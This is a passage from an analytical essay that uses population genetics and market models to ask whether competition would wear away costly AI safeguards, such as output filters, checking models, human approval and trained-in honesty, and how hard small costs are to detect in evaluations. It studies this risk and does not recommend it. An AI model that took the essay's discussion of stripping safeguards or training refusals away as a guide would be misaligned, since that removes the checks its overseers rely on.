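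Types that bear large costs are therefore the most vulnerable to a long unfavorable period. After 100 rounds at a cost of 10% per round, a type that began with half the population makes up about one individual in 38,000. In most industries it would be gone, and a later change in the law would help only if somebody reintroduced the type.

Between these cases, the average can be a poor guide. Kimura's result about fluctuating advantages in the previous section concerned conditions that change at random every generation. In *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment*, Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015) studied new mutations in environments that alternate between conditions. They found that fluctuations make selection less efficient in a broad range of cases, and that selection can fail to separate mutations that are substantially harmful on average from substantially beneficial ones.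 A mutation that is strongly harmful on average but helps in one of the conditions can even be more likely to take over than one that is always neutral or beneficial.

*Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* gives a simulated example in which a new mutation took over a population with an effective size of 1,000, even though its average fitness was about 0.6% below that of the original type. The mutation had a 1% advantage in some periods and a 10% disadvantage in others. This was a single run, so it shows only that such a takeover can happen. In a related result, Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014) show mathematically in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* that switching between two environments can make a takeover more likely than it would be in either environment alone.

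Fluctuations can also strengthen drift. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* simulates fruit flies in which selection favours different gene variants in different seasons, and finds that the effective population is about half what it would be without such selection. This would roughly double how large a cost can be before selection against it outweighs drift.

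These results don't consistently favour costly values. Cvijovic and colleagues also conclude that specialised traits may be hard for populations to keep, even when losing them lowers average fitness. A safeguard that is worth its cost only in occasional emergencies could disappear in the same way. Fluctuations don't always weaken selection, either. *Genomics of cellular proliferation in periodic environmental fluctuations* reports strong selection among existing mutants when researchers raised and lowered the salt level quickly and at regular intervals.

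### Traits that pay off only across environments

Some traits are a burden in any one environment but useful over a series of them. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues simulated one such trait, the ability to develop differently in different environments, in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (2019). In their main simulations, a thousand organisms lived through a sequence of environments drawn from ten possible ones. More adaptable organisms received a larger penalty. In the cases relevant here, each organism experienced only one environment in its life, so it never benefited from being able to live in the others.

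Adaptability evolved anyway when the environment changed every generation. When the environment changed only every 4,000 generations on average, adaptability rose at first because it helped the population adjust. Once the population had adjusted, adaptability only reduced fitness, and selection removed it. The researchers then kept the slower rate of environmental change but made the typical mutation a hundred times smaller. The population now adjusted so slowly that the environment changed again before selection could remove adaptability, so the trait evolved again.

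A company's general safety expertise might follow a similar course. It would help the company adapt to each new set of rules, then look like an unnecessary expense once the rules had been stable for a few years. The company would keep the expertise if the rules changed again before managers cut it.

This protection would not extend to a value that never helps in the short term, because adaptability spread in the simulations by helping organisms adjust to current conditions. Slow or changing selection also doesn't always produce what is best in the long run. In experiments with digital organisms (computer programs that copy themselves with errors), *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* finds that the mutation rates that evolved were not the best ones for long-term adaptation, even when the environment fluctuated.

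### If rounds speed up faster than conditions change

The calculations with seven-week rounds may be too reassuring. If a law stays the same for three years and a safeguard costs 1% per round under it, seven-week rounds allow only 22 rounds, and a type that starts with a 50% share still has 44% at the end. Daily rounds allow almost 1,100, and the type's share falls to about one in 60,000. Even a 0.1% cost would reduce its share from 50% to 25% over that many rounds. If AI development speeds up while legislatures and public opinion do not, costs that previously had too little time to have much effect could eliminate a safeguard before the law changes.

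Simulations by Rago and colleagues support the same conclusion. Populations that adapted quickly lost costly adaptability in each environment, although keeping it would have served them better in the long run. If AI developers became much better at finding and removing small inefficiencies, they could remove safeguards in the same way.

McEnany and Good found that in large populations where many improvements compete at once, a mutation that helps in one environment and hurts in another can be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as an equally good mutation with a constant effect. While conditions are favourable, its carriers multiply and acquire further improvements sooner. Those improvements lead to others, so the head start keeps growing after conditions turn. The mutation can win even if its average effect is worse than that of its rivals.

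A developer that drops a safeguard while nobody demands it might gain in a similar way. It could use the time and money it saves to build better models, and still be ahead when customers or regulators start demanding the safeguard. The advantage would probably be smaller than in the simulations, which assume that lineages never exchange genes. AI companies can copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so a rival that kept the safeguard could get many of the same improvements. McEnany and Good also find that the advantage disappears when the environment changes quickly enough.

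Faster AI development may make conditions change more quickly. Each new leading model can change what customers expect, and a technique that makes models cheaper to run may also make it cheaper to check their actions. The cost of a safeguard might then last only a few rounds, however short they become. Laws usually change more slowly than models, so a cost imposed by law is likely to last more rounds than one that comes from current technology.

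## Small costs carried along by larger improvements

The calculations so far assume that the costly type and the lean type differ in only one respect, but real competitors differ in many, and people choose between whole stalls, firms or models. Suppose a tenant in the soup market who happens to use the expensive stock designs a faster stove, which makes others 20% more likely to copy the stall. Those who do so copy the stock along with the stove. The stall has an advantage of about 19% over an ordinary stall with the cheap recipe (1.20 × 0.99 = 1.188), so the expensive recipe spreads despite its cost.

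### Hitchhiking and interference

Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. The large improvement is the *driver*, its takeover of the population is a *sweep*, and a harmful mutation that spreads with it is a *deleterious passenger*. Hitchhiking weakens the link between a trait's cost and its survival, but it does not favour costly traits as such, since the stove could just as easily have appeared in a stall with cheap stock.

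One improvement can also stop another from spreading. Suppose another tenant finds a way to shorten the queue, worth 5%. A stall can have both improvements only if somebody invents one of them in a stall that already has the other, so the stove usually spreads and the shorter queue disappears. *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*, a study of viruses that infect bacteria, calls this clonal interference. The lean recipe can disappear in the same way, because switching to cheap stock is an improvement of only about 1%.

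The fate of neighbouring genes adds randomness to a gene's own fate, on top of drift. *Genetic draft and quasi-neutrality in large facultatively sexual populations* (Neher and Shraiman, 2011) describes this effect, called genetic draft. It is strong when recombination, the mixing of genes from different individuals, is rare.

### What replaces 1/*N*

Schiffels, Szöllősi and colleagues (2011), in *Emergent Neutrality in Adaptive Asexual Evolution*, calculated how large an effect must be for selection to act on it reliably in a population without recombination. In their main model, the environment keeps changing which variants are better, so there are always new improvements to make. The threshold is

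1/(2*N*) + the number of driver sweeps per generation.

The first term is the usual drift threshold. In a large population that adapts quickly, the second term is much larger. If a driver takes over every 100 rounds, the threshold is about 1%, whether the population is ten thousand or ten billion.

A mutation can take over only if it arises among the descendants of the last sweep and the next sweep starts among its own carriers. Selection therefore has little time between sweeps to act on small effects. Harmful and helpful mutations with effects below the threshold take over at nearly the same rate as mutations with no effect, which Schiffels and colleagues call *emergent neutrality*. In one set of simulations with 2,000 individuals, about 60% of the mutations that took over were passengers, and a fifth of those passengers were harmful. A safeguard with a small benefit could disappear for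 the same reason, if the firm that had it missed the next breakthrough.

*Deleterious passengers in adapting populations* (Good and Desai, 2014) gives a more general rule. A cost *s* takes about 1/*s* generations to have much effect. If it takes fewer generations than that to settle which present member will become the ancestor of the whole population, the cost hardly affects the result. The threshold is therefore roughly one divided by this settling time, which depends on how common large improvements are. In the table, *s*_b is the advantage of a large improvement and *U*_b is the chance that one arises, per individual per generation.

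| Large improvements | Approximate threshold | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/(2*N*) | Lowers the threshold |
| Rare, one sweep at a time | 2*N* × *U*_b × *s*_b, the number of sweeps per generation | Raises it |
| Common, many competing at once | *s*_b / ln(*s*_b/*U*_b) | Hardly changes it |

If a 20% improvement takes over only once every 1,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.1%. By Good and Desai's formula, a new mutation with a cost of 0.1% then takes over about half as often as one with no cost. A mutation with a cost of 1% takes over 9% as often, and one with a cost of 10% takes over 0.7% as often. In a population of a million, mutations with any of these costs would practically never spread by drift alone. A passenger whose cost is as large as the driver's advantage practically never takes over, because the two together are no improvement.

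When many improvements compete at once, the threshold can still be far above the drift threshold. Good and Desai simulated ten million individuals with improvements of 1%, each arising with a chance of one in 100,000 per individual per generation. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.14%, nearly 30,000 times the drift threshold. In *Genetic Diversity in the Interference Selection Limit* (2014), Good, Walczak and colleagues find that when interference between mutations is common enough, the effects of individual mutations matter relatively little, and the overall variation in fitness determines how genomes evolve.

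Large populations are therefore not always good at removing small costs, but this exception depends on a supply of strongly beneficial mutations. Good and Desai note that when fitness depends on a great many tiny effects, the threshold above which selection removes a cost falls slightly as the population grows. The threshold also falls when improvement slows down. Schiffels and colleagues simulated a poorly adapted population in an environment that had stopped changing. Selection fixed the sites with the largest effects first, then those with smaller effects as sweeps became rarer. If AI development follows the same pattern, competition would remove large costs while progress is fast and small ones once the big improvements run out.

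### Evidence from many species

Sweeps may explain why Ohta's theory fits species with large effective populations less well. The theory predicts how steeply the ratio of protein-changing to silent variation should fall from regions of a genome with strong drift to regions with weak drift. In most of the 11 species with high-quality data, Chen and colleagues found a steeper fall than the theory predicted. The mismatch grew with effective population size and with the estimated strength of beneficial mutations. Considered separately, population size explained up to 49% of the variation in the mismatch, and the strength of beneficial mutations explained 64%.

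Sweeps could produce this pattern because they remove variation near the driver, and harmful variants then build up again faster than neutral ones. In simulations where the theory predicted a steepness of 0.40, making beneficial mutations ten times as strong raised the measured steepness from 0.46 to 0.72. The evidence is still limited, partly because eleven species is a small sample. The estimated *share* of mutations that were beneficial also did not predict the mismatch, although more beneficial mutations should mean more sweeps. In the wider set of 59 species, population size explained almost none of the mismatch, perhaps because the data were poorer.

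In his dissertation, Schiffels reaches a compatible conclusion about fruit flies. He attributes a substantial fraction of the genetic differences between two related species to linkage, in which variants spread because of other variants near them on the chromosome.

A population can also improve overall while it accumulates small costs. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated 20,000 individuals for 200,000 generations. Many slightly harmful mutations spread to the whole population, but a much smaller number of beneficial mutations with larger effects made up for the damage.

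### Haldane's cost of selection

Haldane proposed another reason why small costs might persist. In 1957 he calculated how many deaths selection needs to replace one gene variant with a better one. He counted only *selective deaths*, the extra deaths that individuals suffer because they lack the better variant. As *Substitution load revisited* explains, offspring that are never born count as well. If the better variant has a share *p* of a haploid population, there are *s* × (1 − *p*) × *N* selective deaths in a generation. Over the whole takeover, from a starting share *p*₀, they add up to about

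*N* × ln(1/*p*₀).

The size of the cost hardly affects the total number of selective deaths needed to remove it. A smaller cost causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally more generations to remove. If the better variant starts with one individual in 10,000, its takeover requires about 9.2 selective deaths for every member of the population, whether the cost is 0.1% or 10%.

In the soup market, a "death" is a letting in which the new tenant would have copied an expensive stall if not for its cost. If the cheap recipe starts in one stall out of a hundred, it needs about 460 such lettings to take over. Suppose at most ten lettings a year can depend on differences in cost, because luck decides the rest. If the stalls have fifty costly habits and each needs its own 460 lettings, removing them all takes at least 2,300 years. Kimura used Haldane's limit to support the neutral theory,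 arguing that selection could not have driven so many molecular changes.

The limit is weaker than it appears. *Substitution load revisited* argues that a high proportion of deaths can be selective, which would allow more replacements at once. If all hundred lettings depended on the stalls' costs, the 2,300 years would become 230. One death can also count against several traits. If a stall loses its imitators because of the combined effect of twenty costly habits, its disappearance removes one copy of each. Buyers of AI systems often compare products deliberately, so a fairly large share of their choices could depend on performance. Haldane's calculation also doesn't limit deletions by a developer, who can remove a costly component without any firm or model "dying".

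### A cost measured in days of progress

AI models have recently improved so fast that even a fairly large level cost amounts to a short delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the recent doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. If a safeguard lowers performance on such a measure by a fixed fraction *c*, the developer falls behind by

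doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*)).

With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, a 0.1% cost equals a delay of about four hours, a 1% cost about 1.8 days, and a 10% cost about 18½ days. These delays stay the same from one model to the next because the cost reduces each model's capability by a fixed percentage without slowing progress. If a safeguard instead slowed progress by 1%, the developer would fall another 3.7 days behind every year.

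The median lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index was about seven weeks. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months rises by about 32%. If a safeguard lowered a new model's score on that measure by 10%, the model would still be about 19% better than a seven-week-old model without the safeguard. Customers who switched to the new model would get the safeguard along with the improvement.

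A short delay can still decide a close contest. If a rival releases an otherwise equal model without the safeguard on the same day, the safer model is 1% or 10% worse, however fast the field is moving. If progress slowed to one doubling every four years, a 1% loss in performance would equal a delay of three weeks, and a 10% loss would equal more than seven months. The size of the loss also depends on what is measured. A safeguard that shortens the tasks a model can complete by 10% need not lower its developer's revenue by 10%, and one that annoys customers may lower revenue without affecting task length.

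### Separating the cost from the improvement

Hitchhiking protects a harmful mutation from selection only while it stays linked to the beneficial one. Without recombination, the harmful effect remains until a chance mutation removes it. Recombination can separate the two much sooner, by producing an individual that has the beneficial mutation but not the harmful one.

Even a little recombination greatly reduces interference between linked genes. *Survival of the simplest in microbial evolution* calculates how much recombination a microbe needs to escape the burden of interference, and finds a threshold rate about as low as the mutation rate of the whole genome. Average recombination rates in species from different parts of the tree of life are well above this threshold. Small costs can still keep some of the protection that interference gives them. In *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution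 in Sexual Populations*, interference hardly affects beneficial mutations until sweeps become dense, but even sparse sweeps strongly reduce neutral variation, so the fate of genes with little or no effect of their own still depends on the genes near them.

AI developers can deliberately separate a cost from the improvement it came with. This is easy when the cost comes from a safeguard that is a separate component, such as a filter on the model's output, a second model that checks each action, or a rule that a person must approve large payments. The developer can switch the safeguard off and compare the results, although a small difference may be hard to detect. A rival can also copy the improvement and leave out the safeguard. The two products then differ only in the safeguard, so the improvement no longer protects it from competitive selection.

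A value is harder to separate from a capability when both come from the same training. A developer may use overlapping examples to teach a model to follow instructions, admit uncertainty and refuse to deceive people, and no separate part of the model holds the refusal. Removing the refusal takes more training, which may also damage abilities that customers pay for. Some of the apparent cost may also be necessary for the capability. For example, a model that admits uncertainty may seem less helpful in a short conversation but make fewer mistakes in a long task.

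Removing a cost also takes time. At the current pace, removing a 1% level cost gains a developer less than two days, so if the extra training and testing delay the release by a week, the developer is better off keeping the value in that model. Removing a 10% cost could justify a delay of up to 18 days. Removal is more worthwhile if a separate team can do the work without delaying the release, or if the developer can reuse the method, because a single delay then brings a gain in every later model. Where the model's weights are public, outsiders can also try to train the refusal away after release, without delaying the original developer.

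## Whether tests and markets can detect a small cost

A developer who can switch a safeguard off still has to find out whether the product is better without it. In natural selection, by contrast, a bacterium that divides 1% faster than its neighbours takes over the flask even if nobody measures the difference. This is *selection by outcome*, in which the type with the lower cost grows faster. In *selection by choice*, a developer, buyer or investor picks the option that seems better, so a cost matters only if it affects what they see.

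Customers in the soup market can't taste the difference between the two recipes, so they don't select against the expensive one. A tenant who reads the invoices for the stock can see which recipe costs more and select against it. Today's AI models spread mainly because people release them, buy them or pay for the next version, and those people rely on test scores, trials and bills.

### How many questions a comparison needs

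Suppose that a developer gives each of two versions of a model its own set of questions, and both get about half of them right. The scores will differ a little even if the versions are equally good, because one set may be easier and some correct answers are lucky. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions it takes to tell a real gap from this noise. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. To meet it with separate question sets, each version needs

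*n* = 7.85 × (*v*_A + *v*_B) / *δ*²

questions, where *δ* is the gap and *v*_A and *v*_B are the variances of the two versions' scores on a single question. At 50% accuracy each variance is 0.25. A gap of 10 percentage points then takes about 390 questions per version, a gap of 1 point about 39,000, and a gap of 0.1 point about 3.9 million.

A 1% relative cost lowers accuracy from 50% to 49.5%, and detecting that half-point gap takes about 157,000 questions per version. Detecting a 10% cost takes about 1,600 questions per version, and detecting a 0.1% cost takes about 16 million.

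Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing them question by question, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel. He also suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores, which reduces the luck in individual answers. The sum of variances in the formula then becomes

*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K* + *σ*_B²/*K*.

Here *K* is the number of answers per question, *σ*² is the average variance of one version's answers to the same question, and *ω*² measures how much the true gap between the versions varies from question to question. The table gives the number of questions needed to detect a 1-point gap if question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. A correlation of 0.5 might describe two unrelated models, and a correlation of 0.99 might describe two versions of one model that differ only in a minor safeguard.

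| Design | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 33,000 | 26,000 |
| Same questions, 100 answers each | 6,800 | 390 |

(Miller's own example, with a correlation of 0.5 and no luck in the answers, gives 969 questions for a 3-point gap. It sets *ω*² at 1/9, but his assumptions imply 1/12, which gives about 730.)

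In the best case the developer needs only 390 questions, but each version still has to produce 39,000 answers, so pairing and repetition mainly reduce the work of writing questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how much these methods help with real models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap typically has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without either method. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Even with both, a test of this size would miss a 1% cost.

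### Noise in current tests

AI agents that work through many steps are especially inconsistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged by a few words. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

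Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical amount of noise, detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, or 18,000 attempts for each of the two versions being compared. At the rate their agents used tokens, both versions together would use about 15 billion. At $1 per million tokens, the comparison would cost about $15,000, and detecting a 0.1-point gap would cost about $1.5 million. A small company could not afford that, but a company with $10 billion in revenue might consider it worthwhile if it expected the gap to reduce its revenue by 0.1%, or $10 million a year.

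More runs reduce only the errors that vary from run to run. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete 320-minute tasks half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A safeguard that shortened that length by 10% would lower the estimate to 288 minutes, well inside the interval. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In a later note, METR (2026) said that other reasonable ways of fitting the data would lower recent models' estimates by up to 35%.

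The software that connects a model to a test, known as the *harness*, can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's model a best score of 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own method of managing long conversations. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap at any one setting is about 36 points or more. News reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Nobody could have used that comparison to detect a safeguard that lowered Astra's score by 10%.

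Computing resources also affect benchmark scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. A safeguard that runs its own program beside the agent could appear to lower the score under a tight memory limit but not under a generous one.

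OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation to use it. If every version fails the broken tasks, a developer needs about 40% more tasks to detect the same difference between versions on the working ones. Other faults could make a safeguard appear to reduce performance when it doesn't. Some tests accept incomplete solutions, so a version that takes longer to finish the job properly gets no credit for the extra work. Others reject correct solutions that differ in some detail from the expected one.

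Many tests also use an AI model as the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance on a safety test. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this error. In two applications, the usual standard errors were between 53% and 70% too small because they ignored the choice of judge and similar decisions. Messing also cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, was enough to change the top-ranked model.

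Most of these problems affect outsiders more than developers. A buyer has to compare published scores from different setups, while a developer can test both versions on the same tasks and computers, with the same harness and judge, so that many of the errors cancel. The developer can also measure the remaining noise by comparing two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, because any apparent difference between them must be noise. A company that tests its products this carefully could find costs that its customers would not notice.

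### Choosing the higher score without proof

All these sample sizes are for developers who want good evidence before they decide. Others may release whichever version scores higher. The table shows how often the lean version scores higher if it answers half its questions correctly, the costly version loses the stated share of that accuracy, and each version answers a separate set of questions once.

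| Cost | 500 questions each | 10,000 questions each | 1 million questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.6% | 53% | 76% |
| 1% | 56% | 76% | practically always |
| 10% | 94% | practically always | practically always |

With 500 questions, a 1% cost barely shifts the result, but it causes much stronger selection. The costly version wins about 44 comparisons for every 56 that the lean one wins, which corresponds to a selection coefficient of about 22% per choice. For a 0.1% cost, the coefficient is about 2.5%. Choosing a single winner magnifies small differences because the losing version gets nothing, even if it was only slightly behind.

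The result is very different if the developer drops the safeguard only when a test shows a statistically significant cost. With 500 questions, the developer would drop a safeguard with a 1% cost about 3.6% of the time, and one with no cost 2.5% of the time. This rule protects the safeguard well in a single test, but less well if the developer repeats the test with every release and never restores what it has dropped. After twenty independent tests, the chance that the developer has dropped the safeguard is about 52% if it has a 1% cost and 40% if it has none.

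The rule a developer uses to choose between versions can therefore matter more than the size of a small cost. Larger differences between the versions will often determine the choice anyway, as when a costly trait spreads because it comes with a major improvement.

### Experiments on users

A company with many users can measure a safeguard's effect directly by removing it for a random half of them and comparing how many in each half return the following week. The sample-size formula still applies, with users in place of questions. If about half of users normally return, 3.9 million in each group are enough to detect a gap of 0.1 percentage points. A service with 100 million users could detect a gap of about 0.03 percentage points, far below a 1% cost.

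A test needs more users to detect a change in a rarer event. If 2% of users buy a subscription, a 1% cost lowers the figure to 1.98%, and detecting that difference takes about 7.7 million users in each group. A firm that sells to 10,000 businesses can't run a test that large. Even for something that half its customers do, it could reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 percentage points or more.

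These experiments measure a safeguard's net effect, including any users it attracts, but only during the test period. If a safeguard prevents one serious accident in ten million conversations, or earns customers' trust over several years, a two-week experiment will probably record its cost and miss most of its benefit. A company that relies on such experiments may remove safeguards that would have paid for themselves.

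### Costs that appear on the bill

Computers automatically record a model's token use, computing time and response time, so a developer can see some costs without an experiment. If a second model checks each action, its tokens can appear as a separate item on the bill. A 200-token safety rule added to a 20,000-token request makes the request 1% longer every time. ARC Prize reported that its tests of Astra cost $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7% and $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9%. On games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, the harness with OpenAI's method used 49% fewer tokens in total.

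Extra tokens are harder to attribute when they come from the model's own reasoning, because the bill doesn't list those due to caution separately. The developer then has to compare total token use between versions. If the standard deviation of token use per task is about equal to its average, detecting a 1% increase takes about 157,000 tasks per version. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 50% to 49.5% takes the same number, but counting tokens doesn't require grading answers, and a busy service may handle that many tasks in an hour.

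Metered costs are therefore easier to cut than unmetered ones of the same size, even when they pay for a safeguard worth keeping. Suppose a check adds 1% to the computing bill and prevents mistakes that would cost the company twice that. The manager sees the expense every month but would need a large experiment to see the benefit. Because the company is better off with the check, the check might survive selection by outcome, but the manager might still cut it.

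### What a cost-cutter would find

Biologists can measure small costs more easily because they can grow millions of nearly identical competitors in one flask. To measure fitness differences of around 0.1% per generation in the bacterium *E. coli*, Gallet, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Selection Coefficients Below 10⁻³*, still had to count very large samples of cells from large populations and repeat the measurements many times. They also had to separate the effect of each mutation from that of the fluorescent marker they used to identify the cells.

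Long observation can replace some of this precision. *Quantifying Selection with Pool-Seq Time Series Data* estimated selection coefficients as low as 0.2% from yeast that had competed for 540 generations. Over that time, a 0.2% difference changes the ratio of two types almost threefold. An industry would need 540 rounds of competition to provide comparable evidence.

Selection by outcome can act on much smaller differences than biologists can measure. Phytoplankton, tiny organisms that drift in water and photosynthesise, typically have effective populations of around ten million. *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* therefore counts selection as effective in haploid species when a cost exceeds one part in ten million, which is a ten-thousandth of a 0.1% cost. There are far fewer AI developers, and random shocks to a firm can easily outweigh a small cost,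 so selection by outcome would not remove costs this small from the AI industry.

Someone cutting costs would first find safeguards that are separate components with their own running costs. Costs that occur only in a recognisable kind of task are also fairly easy to find. Suppose a scruple affects 1% of tasks and lowers success on those from 50% to 45%. Its average cost is 0.1%, and a general test would need about 16 million questions per version to detect it. A test of only the affected tasks would need about 1,600. Hendrycks's agent that never breaks the law has this kind of cost. A developer could test it only on tasks where an undetected breach would help the agent succeed, or count how often it refuses.

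Small costs are hardest to detect when they are spread across all of a model's behaviour. A model might be slightly less persuasive because it avoids exaggeration, or take a little more care over the interests of people who are not its customers. If this lowers its success rate by 0.05 percentage points on every kind of task, testing a narrower set of tasks doesn't make the drop easier to detect, and only companies that can run enormous experiments are likely to notice it. Even they can't tell which value is responsible without comparing the model to a version that lacks it.

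Selection by outcome could still remove such a value, but only if the loss reaches whoever holds it. If customers don't notice that a model fails slightly more often, they keep paying for it, and the loss falls on their businesses instead of the developer's. But an agent that trades with its own money has less capital for the next deal each time it loses one through honesty, whether or not anybody has measured the difference.

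## How markets turn a cost into lost share or exit

Even when a loss reaches the company that holds a costly value, the effect depends on how that company competes. If the expensive stock adds 1% to the cost of a bowl of soup, the stall loses every customer on the first day in one kind of market, while in another it sells slightly less soup than its neighbours for as long as it stays open.

### Competition on price and on quantity

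A cost does the most damage when products are identical and buyers always choose the cheapest. If one stall makes a bowl for $1.00 and another for $1.01, the first can charge just under $1.01, take the whole market and still make a profit. The second can't match that price without a loss. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Under these conditions, a stall with a 0.1% cost loses the whole market just as one with a 10% cost does, without any rounds of reinvestment. This result requires that the cheaper stall can serve everybody and that customers will switch to save a tenth of a cent.

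Many producers have to choose their capacity before they know the price. An AI company, for example, commits itself to computing capacity well before it sells the output. In *Cournot competition*, each firm chooses a quantity, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the total. Suppose that the price is

*P* = *a* − *Q*,

where *Q* is total output and *a* is the price at which nobody buys. Of the *n* firms, all but one pay *c* per unit, and the remaining one pays *c* + *d* because of a safeguard. One more unit earns a firm the price minus its unit cost, but it also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. Each firm therefore expands until its output equals its margin per unit. Solving for all the firms together, the costly firm produces

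(*a* − *c* − *n* × *d*) / (*n* + 1).

A firm with an extra cost *d* stays active while *d* is below (*a* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms in the market. With *a* = 200 and *c* = 100, it can bear an extra cost of up to 25 in a market of four firms, but only up to 1 in a market of a hundred. The table gives its share of total sales.

| Extra unit cost | 4 firms | 10 firms | 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
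| None | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 24.1% | 9.0% | leaves the market |
| 10% | 15.4% | leaves the market | leaves the market |

With these numbers the threshold is 1/*n* of the unit cost, which resembles the 1/*N* threshold in genetics. But the genetic threshold comes from random drift, while Cournot's model has no randomness. In his model, more firms push the price closer to cost, until the margin no longer covers the safeguard. The threshold also depends on how much buyers will pay. If *a* were 1,100 instead of 200, a firm with ninety-nine rivals could bear an extra unit cost of 10 rather than 1.

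If several firms in the model have the same extra cost, each can stay in the market while *d* is below (*a* − *c*)/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of *lean* firms, those without the extra cost. In a market of a hundred firms, the others can bear an extra cost of 50 if only one firm is lean, but only about 9 if ten are. A firm can therefore stay in the market with a safeguard that would drive it out if it alone had the safeguard, provided nearly all its competitors have it too.

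A firm with higher costs can stay in the market but earn less than its rivals. With four firms, extra unit costs of 0.1%, 1% and 10% leave the costly firm with about 1%, 10% and 70% less profit than each rival. Now suppose every firm also has a fixed cost of 380 per round for product development, however much it sells. A firm with a 1% extra unit cost then loses 11 per round, while each rival makes a profit of 28. The largest extra unit cost a firm could bear falls from 25% to about 0.6%. Training a new AI model is also a fixed cost, so a small extra unit cost could push out a company that barely covers its training bill.

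When products differ, a more expensive one usually loses only some of its buyers. In a common model, the ratio of two products' sales equals the ratio of their prices raised to the power −*σ*, where *σ* measures how readily buyers substitute one for the other. If *σ* is 5, a product that costs 1% more than its rival sells about 5% less, and one that costs 10% more sells 38% less. If the products are almost identical and *σ* is 50, those gaps grow to 39% and 99%. Sales never reach zero in this model, but they can fall too low to cover fixed costs.

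### The market for AI models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration in the market for running language models with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared percentage shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. For firms of equal size, it is 10,000 divided by their number, so the fall is equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. In the Cournot example, a firm with four rivals could bear an extra cost of 20%. The real figure could be very different, because nobody knows how far buyers' willingness to pay for AI exceeds the cost of producing it.

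When a company selling access to an open AI model raised its price by 1%, it lost only slightly more than 1% of its usage, so its revenue hardly changed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. This part of the market ought to come close to Bertrand competition, because anybody can download an open model's weights and sell access to it, and the sellers offer nearly the same product. During 2025 the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

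Demirer and colleagues call this estimate preliminary. It comes from day-to-day price changes, and they could not fully rule out that sellers change prices because demand is changing. There is also reason to doubt that demand stays so unresponsive for long, because a seller that loses 1.1% of its usage for each 1% price rise would maximise its profit by charging eleven times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe with twenty competitors. Either customers respond more strongly over months than over days, or the sellers keep prices low to grow. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, favours the second explanation for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since they charge developers a simple price per token without subscription fees or volume discounts.

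Different models are not interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues find that open models handle less than 30% of the tokens, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Many buyers evidently pay for something the benchmarks don't measure. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That figure probably understates the effect of price, because it comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to be more expensive. Both results leave out people who use a chatbot directly.

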